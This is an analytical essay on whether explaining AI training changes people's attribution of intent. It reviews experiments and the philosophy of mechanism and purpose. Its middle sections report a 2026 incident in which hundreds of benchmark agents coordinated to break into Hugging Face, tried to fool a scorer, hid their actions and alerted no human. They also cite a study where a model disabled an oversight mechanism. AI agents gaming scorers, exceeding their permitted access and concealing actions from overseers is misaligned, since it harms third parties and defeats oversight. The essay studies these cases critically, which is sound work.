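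On average, students held the model almost equally responsible in the two versions, at 49.89 with the agent wording and 49.14 with the instrument wording. Petersen and Almor found an effect of wording only when they accounted for the students' self-reported experience with AI. Students with little experience held the model more responsible after reading the agent version, but students with more experience did not (p = .032 for the interaction).

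They also report that the agent wording lowered ratings of the company's responsibility, although the average rating was slightly higher for the agent version (72.07) than for the instrument version (69.29). The reported effect comes from a statistical model in which the influence of the wording depends on experience, so it is not a difference between the two groups' averages. The study had 122 participants, and their ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

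### Experience with AI

Evidence that people attribute less to a system the better they know it would indirectly support Weizenbaum's maxim that to explain is to explain away. The students in Petersen and Almor's experiment fit this pattern. The quarter with the least experience of AI gave the model an average responsibility score of 59.64, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.83. Petersen and Almor suggest that experienced people are less influenced by wording that presents the system as an agent because they already have a mechanistic picture of the system and do not need to rely on the text for one.

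But nobody assigned these students to have more or less experience, so those who use AI a great deal may differ from the others in many other ways, including how much they like technology and how readily they blame it. The students also rated their own experience, and the median was 10 out of 100, so most of those in the upper half were still far from expert. And using a chatbot every day doesn't teach anyone how training changed its parameters.

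Studies of people who work with robots have had similar but uncertain results. Petersen and Almor describe two by Kopp and colleagues. In the first, factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when they read that it was called Paul and waited patiently during the lunch break than when they read that it was called UR-5 and that someone had switched it to idle mode. The effect did not appear in the second study, with technology students. Kopp and colleagues thought the students' greater experience with robots might explain this, but noted that the two studies also used somewhat different methods. Even technology students may know much less about a particular robot than the engineers who programmed it.

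### Being told that an AI is behind the behaviour

Some experimenters don't explain the system and tell people only whether a human or an AI produced what they see. That information alone changed how Rao and colleagues' participants classified ironic replies, but it made almost no difference in Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues' *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025).

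Participants saw a virtual woman who was building a model from blocks. On each trial she looked at some of three blocks, and the participant had to decide whether she was asking for one or just inspecting them. For one half of the experiment, the researchers told participants that her gaze was based on recordings of human eye movements. For the other half, they said an AI had generated it. Both halves used the same types of gaze. The researchers recruited 170 people and analysed data from 125.

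Her behaviour had large effects. Participants handed over a block on 87 per cent of trials when she made eye contact and on 51 per cent when she did not. When she looked at a block, made eye contact and looked at the same block again, the figure was 98 per cent. Participants' beliefs about the source of her gaze had no significant overall effect (p = .300).

Hechler and colleagues state in their abstract that people were more likely to see communicative intent in a human-controlled agent when the cues were ambiguous. A significant interaction supports this (p = .003), but the differences behind it are very small. When the agent looked twice at the same block without making eye contact, participants gave it a block on 61.4 per cent of trials if they believed a human controlled its gaze and 59.9 per cent if they believed an AI did. When the agent made eye contact but did not look at the same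 block again, the figures were 77.3 and 76.6 per cent. Neither difference was significant, and the interaction disappeared when the researchers analysed each half of the experiment separately.

Beforehand, the label led people to expect the AI version to be a worse communicator and less enjoyable to interact with. But these expectations had little influence on how they interpreted her eyes, and after each half their ratings of the two versions no longer differed.

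One reason may be that the two labels did not differ much. Even in the "human" half, participants heard only that her movements were modelled on human recordings, not that a person was there asking for a block. The cover story also told them that she would sometimes need one. A participant could therefore hand it over without thinking that she wanted anything, much as people take their card when a cash machine beeps. So the result is better evidence that people keep responding to an AI's social signals than that they attribute intent to it.

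### Why an impression may survive an explanation

Hechler and colleagues suggest that their result may also arise because eye contact automatically triggers reasoning about other minds, whatever a person explicitly believes. Older research on simple moving shapes makes this plausible. Heider and Simmel's viewers could see that they were watching geometric shapes but still described the shapes as having intentions. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016) found that such impressions can affect what people do even when they are trying to ignore the shapes. Their participants steered a disc round a screen to collect dots, and did worse when irrelevant moving shapes pointed at the disc as if chasing it.

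These findings apply fairly well to the boat in the lagoon, which is also a small shape moving on a screen. Someone who fully understands its training may still see it going after the targets, just as someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer. Measuring the lines does correct the belief that they differ, and an account of training might likewise correct a viewer's judgement without changing the impression. The findings apply less well to language models, because a chat transcript has no motion or eye contact, and any impression it gives comes from reading sentences, usually at leisure.

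People may also need time and effort to apply what they know. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked professional physical scientists to judge explanations of natural phenomena, some of which wrongly cited a purpose. The scientists accepted more of these when they had to answer quickly. Evidently, their training had not removed the tendency to explain nature by purpose, and they had to suppress it. Something similar could happen to an AI engineer who skims hundreds of transcripts in a day and writes that a model "wanted" to pass a test.

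The comparison is limited because a trained network, unlike a mountain, may well contain something that works as a goal. Scientists agree that a mountain has no purpose, so the experimenters could count every purposive explanation of one as an error. An engineer who says under time pressure that the model wanted to pass might be making a mistake, or might be giving a correct description that she would have rejected with more time to think.

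Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) gave a more general account of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things. In their theory, people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to understand and predict something, and when they want company. The need to predict is the most relevant here. As Petersen and Almor explain it, treating an unpredictable system as an agent with goals and beliefs helps people reason about it, and they need to do this less once they have another way to reason about it.

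If that is right, the effect of an explanation should depend on whether it helps people predict the system. Weizenbaum's account of ELIZA's rules helped, but an account of gradient-based optimisation mostly does not, because it leaves out the finished network's rules. The theory therefore predicts that people will keep attributing intent to trained networks after an explanation that would have changed their minds about ELIZA. It would also explain why the machine video had so little effect, since knowing that a model picks a probable next word hardly helps anyone guess what it will write.

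The evidence for applying the theory to AI is mixed. Petersen and Almor gave their students a standard questionnaire on how readily they anthropomorphise things in general, and the scores did not help to predict how much responsibility the students gave the model (p = .169). They note that this goes against the theory, though other researchers have also found the questionnaire a poor predictor. The theory's other two influences may sustain attribution even when people no longer need help predicting the system's behaviour. A lonely user may want a chatbot to care about her even if she can predict its replies, and a chatbot that talks like a person will still remind users of people.

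### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures people's attributions for a single action by an AI system before and after explaining the gradient-based training that led to it. No published experiment seems to have done this, though one may exist, since the relevant work is scattered across psychology, robotics and computer science.

The closest study to this question is probably *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), though it is about persuasion and did not set out to test attribution of intent. Participants play the part of a language model going through training. The 141 people who did the exercise reported higher AI literacy afterwards than 133 controls (55.22 against 51.44), so a short lesson can teach the public something about training. The study also shows why a control group is necessary. Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who did the exercise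 and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the controls. Without the controls, the first drop could have been mistaken for an effect of learning about training.

For the missing experiment, every participant could watch the same recording of the boat in the lagoon and answer a set of questions. The experimenter would then randomly assign each person to read one of two texts. One would explain how gradient-based optimisation produced the network and that the score plays no part once training has stopped. The other, a control, would explain how the game draws water and boats. Everyone would then answer the same questions again.

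The two texts should be equally long and equally difficult, because reading any explanation can change people's answers. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, watching any of the three videos made participants more confident in their ratings. The training text should not say that the network "tries" to score, for the reason discussed with the fertiliser story. It also should not say that the boat therefore wants nothing, because a drop in attribution might then mean only that participants had accepted the writer's conclusion.

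To separate literal from figurative attribution, the experimenter could ask about the sentence "The boat wants points" and offer four answers:

- It is literally true.
- It is not literally true, but it is a useful way to describe what the boat does.
- It is misleading even as a description.
- I don't know.

On a single scale of agreement, a move from the first answer to the second would not show up, or would look like a small drop. Participants should also rate a mechanistic description separately, and say how likely the boat is to follow the targets if someone moves them to another inlet. The experimenter can then run the boat in the altered game and pay people for accurate predictions, so that they have a reason to report what they expect instead of what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

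The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two averages, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With a *d* of 0.3 this gives about 175 people per group, or 350 in total. On a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a *d* of 0.3 is a difference of 0.45 points. Groups of this size would also have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 35 per cent in the share of people who choose "literally true".

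Asking the questions before the text as well as after it makes the experiment more sensitive. If a person's first and second ratings correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36 per cent of the variation in the second, and about 112 people per group would give the same power. But some people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent. The experimenter can check for this by giving some participants the questions only after the text.

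To conclude with some confidence that the training text makes no difference, the experimenter needs more than a non-significant result. She should decide beforehand how small a difference would count as negligible, then test whether the true difference lies within that range. If there is no true effect, she needs about 190 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference is smaller than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

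A short quiz would show whether people had understood the training text, but the main analysis should include those who fail it. Removing them would leave only the most attentive readers in the training group, which would then no longer be comparable with the control group.

To test the prediction drawn from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, a third group could read an accurate account of the rules the finished system follows, detailed enough for them to work out its next move. Nobody has published such rules for the CoastRunners boat, so the experimenter would have to train a much smaller network whose rules researchers could work out. If attribution falls after people read the rules but not after they read about the training, then it depends on whether an explanation helps them predict the system. If both texts lower attribution equally, knowing that the system is a mechanism may be enough to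 lower it.

The same design could show whether knowledge removes the impression of intent or only suppresses it. Half of each group would have to answer within a few seconds, as Kelemen's scientists did. If the training text lowers attribution only among people who have time to think, they are probably suppressing an impression they still have. This version needs a much larger sample because it compares the text's effect with and without time pressure. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those two effects, the experimenter would need about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all.

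## How evaluators who know the training describe what AI agents want

Professional evaluators know that gradient-based optimisation produces the systems they study, which is the kind of general knowledge that experimenters have tried to give the public in a few minutes. If this knowledge removed the appearance of intent, evaluators should say little about what AI agents want. An incident in July 2026 shows how one group of evaluators explained a harmful action, and it started a public argument about whether describing AI agents as wanting things is justified.

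In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was a language model that used software tools to work on a task over many steps. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July. OpenAI then allowed three outside investigators to spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

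### The motives the investigators described

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test, rather than by stealing answers. The explanation starts with a fault in the test, ExploitGym, whose developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and wrote that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and METR traced the attack to that search.

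The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included any such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by handing in the answer it already had. This mistake is some of the best evidence that beliefs and goals explain the episode. The real scorer gave the agents no reason to do the extra work, but the work makes sense if they had a goal of passing and were acting on what they had written about the scorer. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that agents with good evidence that the scorer checks only the answer will hand it in and stop.

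METR's main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each transcript with every reason the agent seemed to give.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
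|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent received between three and four labels, and nearly all of them received both of the top two, so the labels are weak evidence of whether the agents were mainly after the scorer or solutions. METR's conclusion depends more on a further step, in which an AI system chose one primary motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60 per cent of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. METR warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that the investigators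 had no time to inspect the labels carefully. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It names learning how the scorer works as the most common reason but omits the warning.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported instead that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. An agent that wants a solution should lose interest once it is confident that none exists, while an agent that wants to fool the scorer should carry on. METR noted that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, which favours METR's own account. But it also found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and joined it hoping to find something useful. Saying that those agents "wanted to understand the scorer" may therefore be too precise.

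The investigators also wrote that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and described some of them as altruistic. Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* illustrated this with two words from one agent's log, "Sacrifice rational." In METR's longer extract, the agent has just written that its own utility is "maybe already near zero". It believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it saw itself as giving up very little. Another agent had first proposed one kind of risky experiment, but cancelled when its own turn came because it judged the danger to its score too high. These cases are compatible with some concern for other agents, but they are weaker evidence of it than the word "altruism" suggests.

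We would expect an agent trying to fool a scorer that reads its transcript to hide incriminating thoughts as well as incriminating actions. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions, but METR searched the transcripts for attempts to disguise the reasoning and found none. The investigators were unsure why. They suggested that the agents may have known that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, or may have learned during training to be unconcerned about scorers reading them. The first suggestion adds a belief to the explanation, and the second refers to a learned habit. The investigators were willing to use either kind of explanation, depending on the behaviour they were explaining.

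They also held back from attributing some motives. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasons for tampering with their records always concerned the automatic scorer, and the agents "only rarely" seemed motivated to escape detection by people. Someone who read deliberate deceit into everything the agents did would not have distinguished between deceiving a scorer and deceiving people. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that deceives only a test program calls for different precautions from one that deceives its supervisors.

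### What the investigators could not find out

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. METR could not query the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not test their explanation by telling new copies that the scorer checks only the answer and watching what they did. They had to infer motives from records of what the agents had written and done.

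OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed on seven questions about matters such as the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The investigation left to others three topics that METR had proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That could explain much of the apparent altruism, but METR could not pursue it. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

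These restrictions limit what the incident can show about attribution. The investigators knew how developers train language models in general, but not which rewards had produced this model's behaviour. Their report shows that people can have that general knowledge and still describe a model as having motives, but it cannot show whether the investigators would have written differently after reading the model's full training history. An engineer who knew that the model had earned rewards for answering other agents' requests might have written "it responds to requests" where METR wrote that it wanted to help.

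OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty extracts of the agents' reasoning word for word, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. Several paraphrases have "[Excitement]" in place of the agent's own words. Some of the word-for-word extracts do sound excited, including one that begins "OH MY GOD!", but for the paraphrased ones readers have to rely on the investigators' interpretation. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

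The most serious limitation is that AI agents did most of the work of reading the transcripts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators could not have read them all in the time available. The agents they used were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR caught these agents making errors and expected that it had missed others. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to malicious code, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule that out.

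A language model made the attributions behind the figure of 97 out of 100, and three people then adopted them after limited checking. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often human evaluators would see the same motive in the same transcripts. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people has the same weakness, and an AI reader biased towards the agents could easily have undercounted such attempts.

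### Objections from people who know the technology

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident in a widely read essay as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", with "brave comrades" among the agents. Critics replied within days. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI* quotes a post in which Christian Catalini, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also works on AI, wrote that "The model did not want to escape" and that the agents did not want to sacrifice themselves. He blamed the race between AI companies, which he thinks gives researchers a strong incentive to neglect security. He told Axios there was "no evil intent" because the agents were solving the problem on which their developers had repeatedly drilled them.

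Catalini is probably right that training on tests had a lot to do with it. A system that has long been rewarded for passing tests may well go to great lengths to pass another. But his explanation does not rule out the goal that METR described, because solving a problem is itself purposeful. He denies evil intent, which METR had not claimed. VUB, a university in Brussels, published a similar argument from its professor Ann Dooms, who wrote that the agents had not developed "malicious intentions" and were working within an inadequate system for scoring and detecting their actions. An agent can pursue a high score without malice, much as a student can cheat on an exam without wishing anyone harm.

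The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected more broadly. He told Axios that "Agents do what their code tells them to do", and compared them to water finding its way down a slope. That describes ELIZA well, because Weizenbaum wrote its rules himself. But OpenAI's programmers wrote code that trains and runs a network, and no line of it instructs agents to set up a message board. Water also stays in a hollow even if there is lower ground beyond the rim, whereas some agents gave up their own chance of a score to get information that might help later, which is more like climbing the rim. Seth could correctly answer that a physical process inside the computer produced that behaviour too, but then his comparison would apply equally to a person's brain.

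Seth and Catalini also worried about the effects of the language. According to Gizmodo, Seth thought it could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and lead some to believe that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argued that words such as "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience, and that the talk of civilizations drew attention away from OpenAI's failures. She pointed out that neither METR nor OpenAI had used the word "civilizations" in its report. METR's investigators did, however, write of altruism, frustration and excitement, and put only some of their more colourful terms in quotation marks.

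In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) used Dennett's terms to accuse the AI industry of treating the intentional stance as the only explanation worth having and rejecting the design stance. He argued that this suits the companies because it moves accountability from a system's designers to the system itself. Salvaggio still often asks what a model is trying to do and finds the question useful, but he thinks designers should then ask where the "trying" came from and what they had been trying to make the model do. He also criticised people who rely only on the design stance and treat a language model as completely predictable.

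METR's report only partly fits Salvaggio's description of the industry. Its answer to the question about ExploitGym largely describes design decisions. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, a shared software service let them find one another, and large computing budgets let some of them continue for days. But OpenAI had asked for that question, and ExploitGym's flaws were largely other people's, while the question about OpenAI's own training was out of scope. Readers therefore learn a good deal about what the agents seemed to want and very little about how OpenAI's training made them that way. Salvaggio objects to this imbalance, but in this case the terms of the investigation caused it, and removing the mental verbs from the report would not have supplied the missing information.

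Describing an AI agent as having intent need not excuse its developer either. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, imagined a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns carrying out the same attack. People could hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the interns had intentions. Platformer, a technology newsletter, likewise maintained that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour even though they do not fully control it. A writer can therefore consistently blame a company while describing its agents as having goals. Readers might still blame the company less after reading such a description, but that has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence from Petersen and Almor's study of "Dr. A.I." was too weak to settle it.

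### Defences of intentional description

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that the agents are not human but that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without anthropomorphising language. Mallen helped research Patel's essay and had no part in the METR investigation. Patel similarly said in an addendum quoted by Gizmodo that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when the behaviour makes no sense without it.

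The difficulty of describing the agents' behaviour without the language of intent is fairly weak evidence that they have intentions. People also find it hard to describe evolution without saying that a species developed a feature "in order to" survive. Mallen does identify a real drawback of avoiding such language, though. A list of only the text each agent received and produced would leave out what connected thousands of actions by hundreds of agents, which is that most of the actions made sense as attempts to get past a scorer. If the scorer had worked differently, we would expect different actions.

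Goedecke accepted that two explanations fit the facts: the agents decided to cooperate to achieve their goals, or their training data had conditioned them to take certain actions. But he argued that someone who thinks of AI systems as broadly human-like can explain much of the social behaviour at once, including the sacrifices, the hierarchy of planners and workers, the help given without reward, and the arguments, while someone who thinks of them only as programs has to find a new explanation for each. Like Dennett, he used a chess program, Stockfish, to show that a machine's moves can be easier to explain by its aims than by its calculations.

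The Stockfish example is convincing, but it supports a narrower claim than Goedecke's conclusion. One can predict Stockfish's play by assuming that it wants to win, without assuming that it resembles a person in any other way. Goedecke also made his list after the event, and it includes both cooperation and refusal to cooperate, so it is weak evidence for a theory that would have fitted either outcome. The earlier predictions he cited of coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents, the oldest from 2009, are stronger evidence.

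Some of METR's findings fit poorly with the view that the agents were broadly human-like. One would expect some members of a large group of people to free-ride on the others' work, but the investigators did not notice any agents doing this. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Yet a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Among 1,200 employees with similar doubts, at least one would probably have reported the matter. The narrower assumption that the agents were trying to pass the test fits the lack of reports better, since it gives no reason to expect any. It fits less well with the help they gave to agents working on other tasks.

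One way to separate useful intentional language from decoration is to ask whether it predicts behaviour. Someone who says "The agents were looking for information about the scorer" should expect the agents to act differently if they already had that information, so the claim could turn out to be false. It is hard to say what the agents would have done differently if they had been a crowd rather than a "civilization", or dutiful comrades rather than brave ones. Such dramatic words can make a long story easier to follow, but they also invite readers to assume feelings and loyalties that nobody has tested for. An investigator can drop these words and keep the claim about the agents' goal.

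### The comparison with ape-language research

A year before the incident, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had criticised how other AI researchers attribute intent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not want. It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers thought she had invented a phrase, but she could equally have been making two separate signs, one for the water and one for the bird.

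The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about this work but became its most effective critic. He recorded a chimpanzee called Nim with its trainers and counted what Nim signed. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest famous "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, in no grammatical order. Terrace proposed that the apes had learned only that making many signs for something they wanted tended to bring it sooner, which is simpler than learning language. The earlier researchers had not ruled this out because they had never stated it as an alternative.

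Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on scheming. They asked researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, state their theories more clearly and avoid unwarranted mentalistic language. In many of the studies they reviewed, researchers gave a model a goal and then revealed that its developers wanted something else. In one, they told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. When the model then disabled an oversight mechanism, it was hard to tell whether the model had a goal of its own or was following a forceful instruction, just as it was hard to tell whether Nim was using language or responding to a trainer's cue.

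They gave reasons to take seriously the possibility that AI systems can scheme, including the reward hacking already seen in trained systems and the many human schemes described in training data. They also used mental verbs themselves. Describing an experiment in which a model gave wrong answers on instruction, they wrote that it "clearly knows the answer", because it readily gave the right answer under different instructions. That control condition justifies the word "knows" and shows the kind of evidence they would accept for using a mental verb.

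Their criticism of cueing applies less to the Hugging Face incident than to the studies they reviewed. Nobody wrote a scenario to make the agents break into another company, and the agents were instructed to use only the intended method on each target. Defenders of research on scheming can fairly say that the earlier, artificial experiments pointed to something that later happened without an experimenter asking for it. But the agents cued one another. Over 90 per cent of those already active on the board quickly joined the attack, a quarter of the sample had apparently received an assignment, and one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

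A mundane alternative, of the sort Terrace proposed, is that many agents simply did what the messages in front of them suggested. A few agents may have been steering towards the scorer while hundreds of others followed. METR's evidence about the agents' false belief fits the leaders better than the followers. An agent that copies its neighbours will also copy their statements about the scorer, so its chain of thought will mention the scorer whether or not the scorer affected its decision. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well chains of thought reflect a model's actual reasoning. In experiments where a hint changed a model's answer, the model disclosed using the hint in its written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

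METR used counts as well as anecdotes, which answers one of the criticisms, but it had no control condition. Its transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. With the other transcripts, the investigators could have compared agents whose tasks were possible with agents whose tasks were not. They could also have counted how many agents that never found the board searched for information about the scorer without another agent suggesting it. A high rate would count strongly against the idea that most agents were only following others.

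### Attribution without a comparison group

Like Clark with the boat, METR's investigators knew how developers train such systems and still attributed motives to them. They were mostly cautious about which motives the agents had and how reliably the AI readers had identified them, and much less about whether "motive" was the right word. Their report does not make clear whether they meant the word literally.

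The case cannot show how much difference the investigators' knowledge of training made. They might have attributed even more intent without it, but no comparable group read the same transcripts without knowing how developers train such models. Catalini and Seth, who also understand the technology, rejected descriptions of AI agents as wanting things. These people are an unusual sample. METR and Redwood study the dangers of AI systems that pursue unwanted goals, so their staff may be quicker than others to recognise such goals. People who publish objections to anthropomorphism probably held firm views before July.

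The investigators also all knew from the start that they were reading about AI agents that had attacked a company. Stuart and Kneer's potato-field experiment gave some evidence that a harmful outcome can change what people say a machine knew beforehand, so knowing about the attack may have influenced how the investigators interpreted the agents' earlier actions. A better procedure would be to give several readers the same transcripts, cut off before the attack began, and mix in transcripts from agents that never took part. The readers would say what each agent wanted and predict its next step. Comparing their answers with one another and with what the agents did next would show whether the motives they saw helped them predict the agents' behaviour.

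## Whether a mechanistic explanation excludes a purposive one

Seth and Catalini treated a mechanical account of the Hugging Face attack as a reason not to speak of AI agents wanting things, and many people make a similar inference about trained systems in general. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient-based optimisation fully explains why a trained system behaves as it does.
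2. If an explanation that mentions no goals fully accounts for some behaviour, goals played no part in producing it.
3. A system whose goals never play a part in its behaviour has no goals.
4. Therefore, trained systems have no goals.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Philosophers were arguing about premise 2 long before anyone applied it to neural networks, because a complete science of the brain seems to rule out human intentions in the same way.

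### What training explains

Training explains less than Premise 1 implies. The CoastRunners boat's training history explains the values of the network's parameters, but not how the network computed a particular left turn from the pixels on the screen.

The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), where he asked why a warbler had left New Hampshire one night in August. The proximate causes of its departure include the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The ultimate causes lie in the history of the species. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so natural selection favoured birds that responded to shorter days by leaving. Biologists need both kinds of explanation, and neither can replace the other.

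A trained network's training history supplies the ultimate causes of its behaviour, and its run-time computation supplies the proximate ones. The claim that the boat steers by where the points are is about its run-time computation, so it is compatible with the claim that circling earned reward in training. Someone who says "it doesn't want points, it was only trained to circle" makes the same mistake as someone who says a fox isn't after the rabbit because natural selection made it hunt.

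A defender of the argument can repair premise 1 by adding the run-time computation. Engineers can in principle record every multiplication the network performs between the pixels and the turn, and the record will contain no reference to goals. But the repaired premise no longer depends on how the network was trained. It would apply equally to a handwritten program and, if neuroscience is ever completed, to a brain. The argument then depends entirely on premise 2.

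### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, defended a version of premise 2 for human beings. He imagined a neurophysiological theory that could explain and predict every movement of the body except those caused by outside forces. In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. The theory would explain his climbing by the states of his nerves and muscles, without reference to the hat.

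Malcolm considered a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat. He argued that if the man's neurophysiological states are enough to move him up the ladder, he would have climbed in exactly the same way without wanting the hat. He reasoned that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first, so the man's wish did not cause his climbing. If a neurophysiological theory explains every movement this way, no wish or intention ever causes one.

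Malcolm rejected the view that both explanations could be true, with the neural one more fundamental, because he thought the two rest on different kinds of principle. Scientists would have to discover that a certain brain state produces a certain movement. But the principle that people do what they believe they must do to get what they want, if nothing at all interferes, is true because of what "want" means. Discoveries about the brain could not support or refute this principle, although they could show that it applies to nobody. Malcolm also accepted premise 3. He thought that purposes are so closely connected with behaviour that there would be no purposes if they never affected it.

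The weak step is the claim that the man would have climbed anyway. The positions of a key's molecules are enough to explain why it opens a lock, but a key of a different shape might not have opened it, because its molecules would have been in different positions. Similarly, if the man's wish for his hat depends on the state of his brain, then without the wish his brain would have been different, and he might have stayed on the ground. Malcolm dismissed as meaningless the view that an intention is identical with a brain state, but this reply requires only that the intention depend on the brain state. *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, recounts that Alvin Goldman soon answered Malcolm by describing a type of case where both explanations hold for the same behaviour.

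In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he was "not entirely convinced" and had not proved the two explanations incompatible. But he reported that movements tend to lose "the aspect of action" for him when he thinks of them as having neural causes, especially if he imagines a technician controlling them. He left open whether a misleading analogy was responsible for this effect. Weizenbaum expected an explanation of ELIZA to have a similar effect on its users.

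Being able to predict behaviour from its mechanism does not seem to rule out a purpose. If a technician could predict every movement of a boy's legs from his neural states as he ran after a ball, he would still turn and follow the ball when it changed direction, because light from it would reach his eyes and change his brain. If she controlled his legs directly, they would keep to her programme wherever the ball went, and he would no longer be chasing it. A trained network is more like the boy whose movements she predicts, because the optimisation procedure stops acting on it when training ends.

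Malcolm's argument would also rule out human intentions if the theory he imagined were true. He accepted this, and concluded that nobody could consistently assert the theory, since asserting something is an intentional act. But people who use the argument against AI systems usually want to keep their own intentions, so they need a reason why a complete mechanistic explanation would rule out goals in a network but not in a brain. Malcolm's reasoning depends on whether a complete explanation exists, not on whether anyone has it, so it is not enough that engineers can record a network's arithmetic while nobody can yet do the same for a brain.

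### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

Kim (1990) reopened the debate in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* with the general principle that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation". If one investigator says that lightning alone burned down a house and another says that an arsonist alone did, we would normally reject at least one explanation. But we can accept both a short circuit and dry timber as explanations of a fire, because each is incomplete. We can also explain a burst pipe both by the water freezing and by what its molecules did, because the first explanation depends on the second.

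Kim therefore held that one piece of behaviour can have both a mechanistic and a purposive explanation, provided that one of them is incomplete or depends on the other. The explanation "The boat steers by where the points are" meets this condition because its truth depends on what the network computes. Kim's principle would exclude only a goal that moved the boat independently of the network, and nobody has proposed such a goal.

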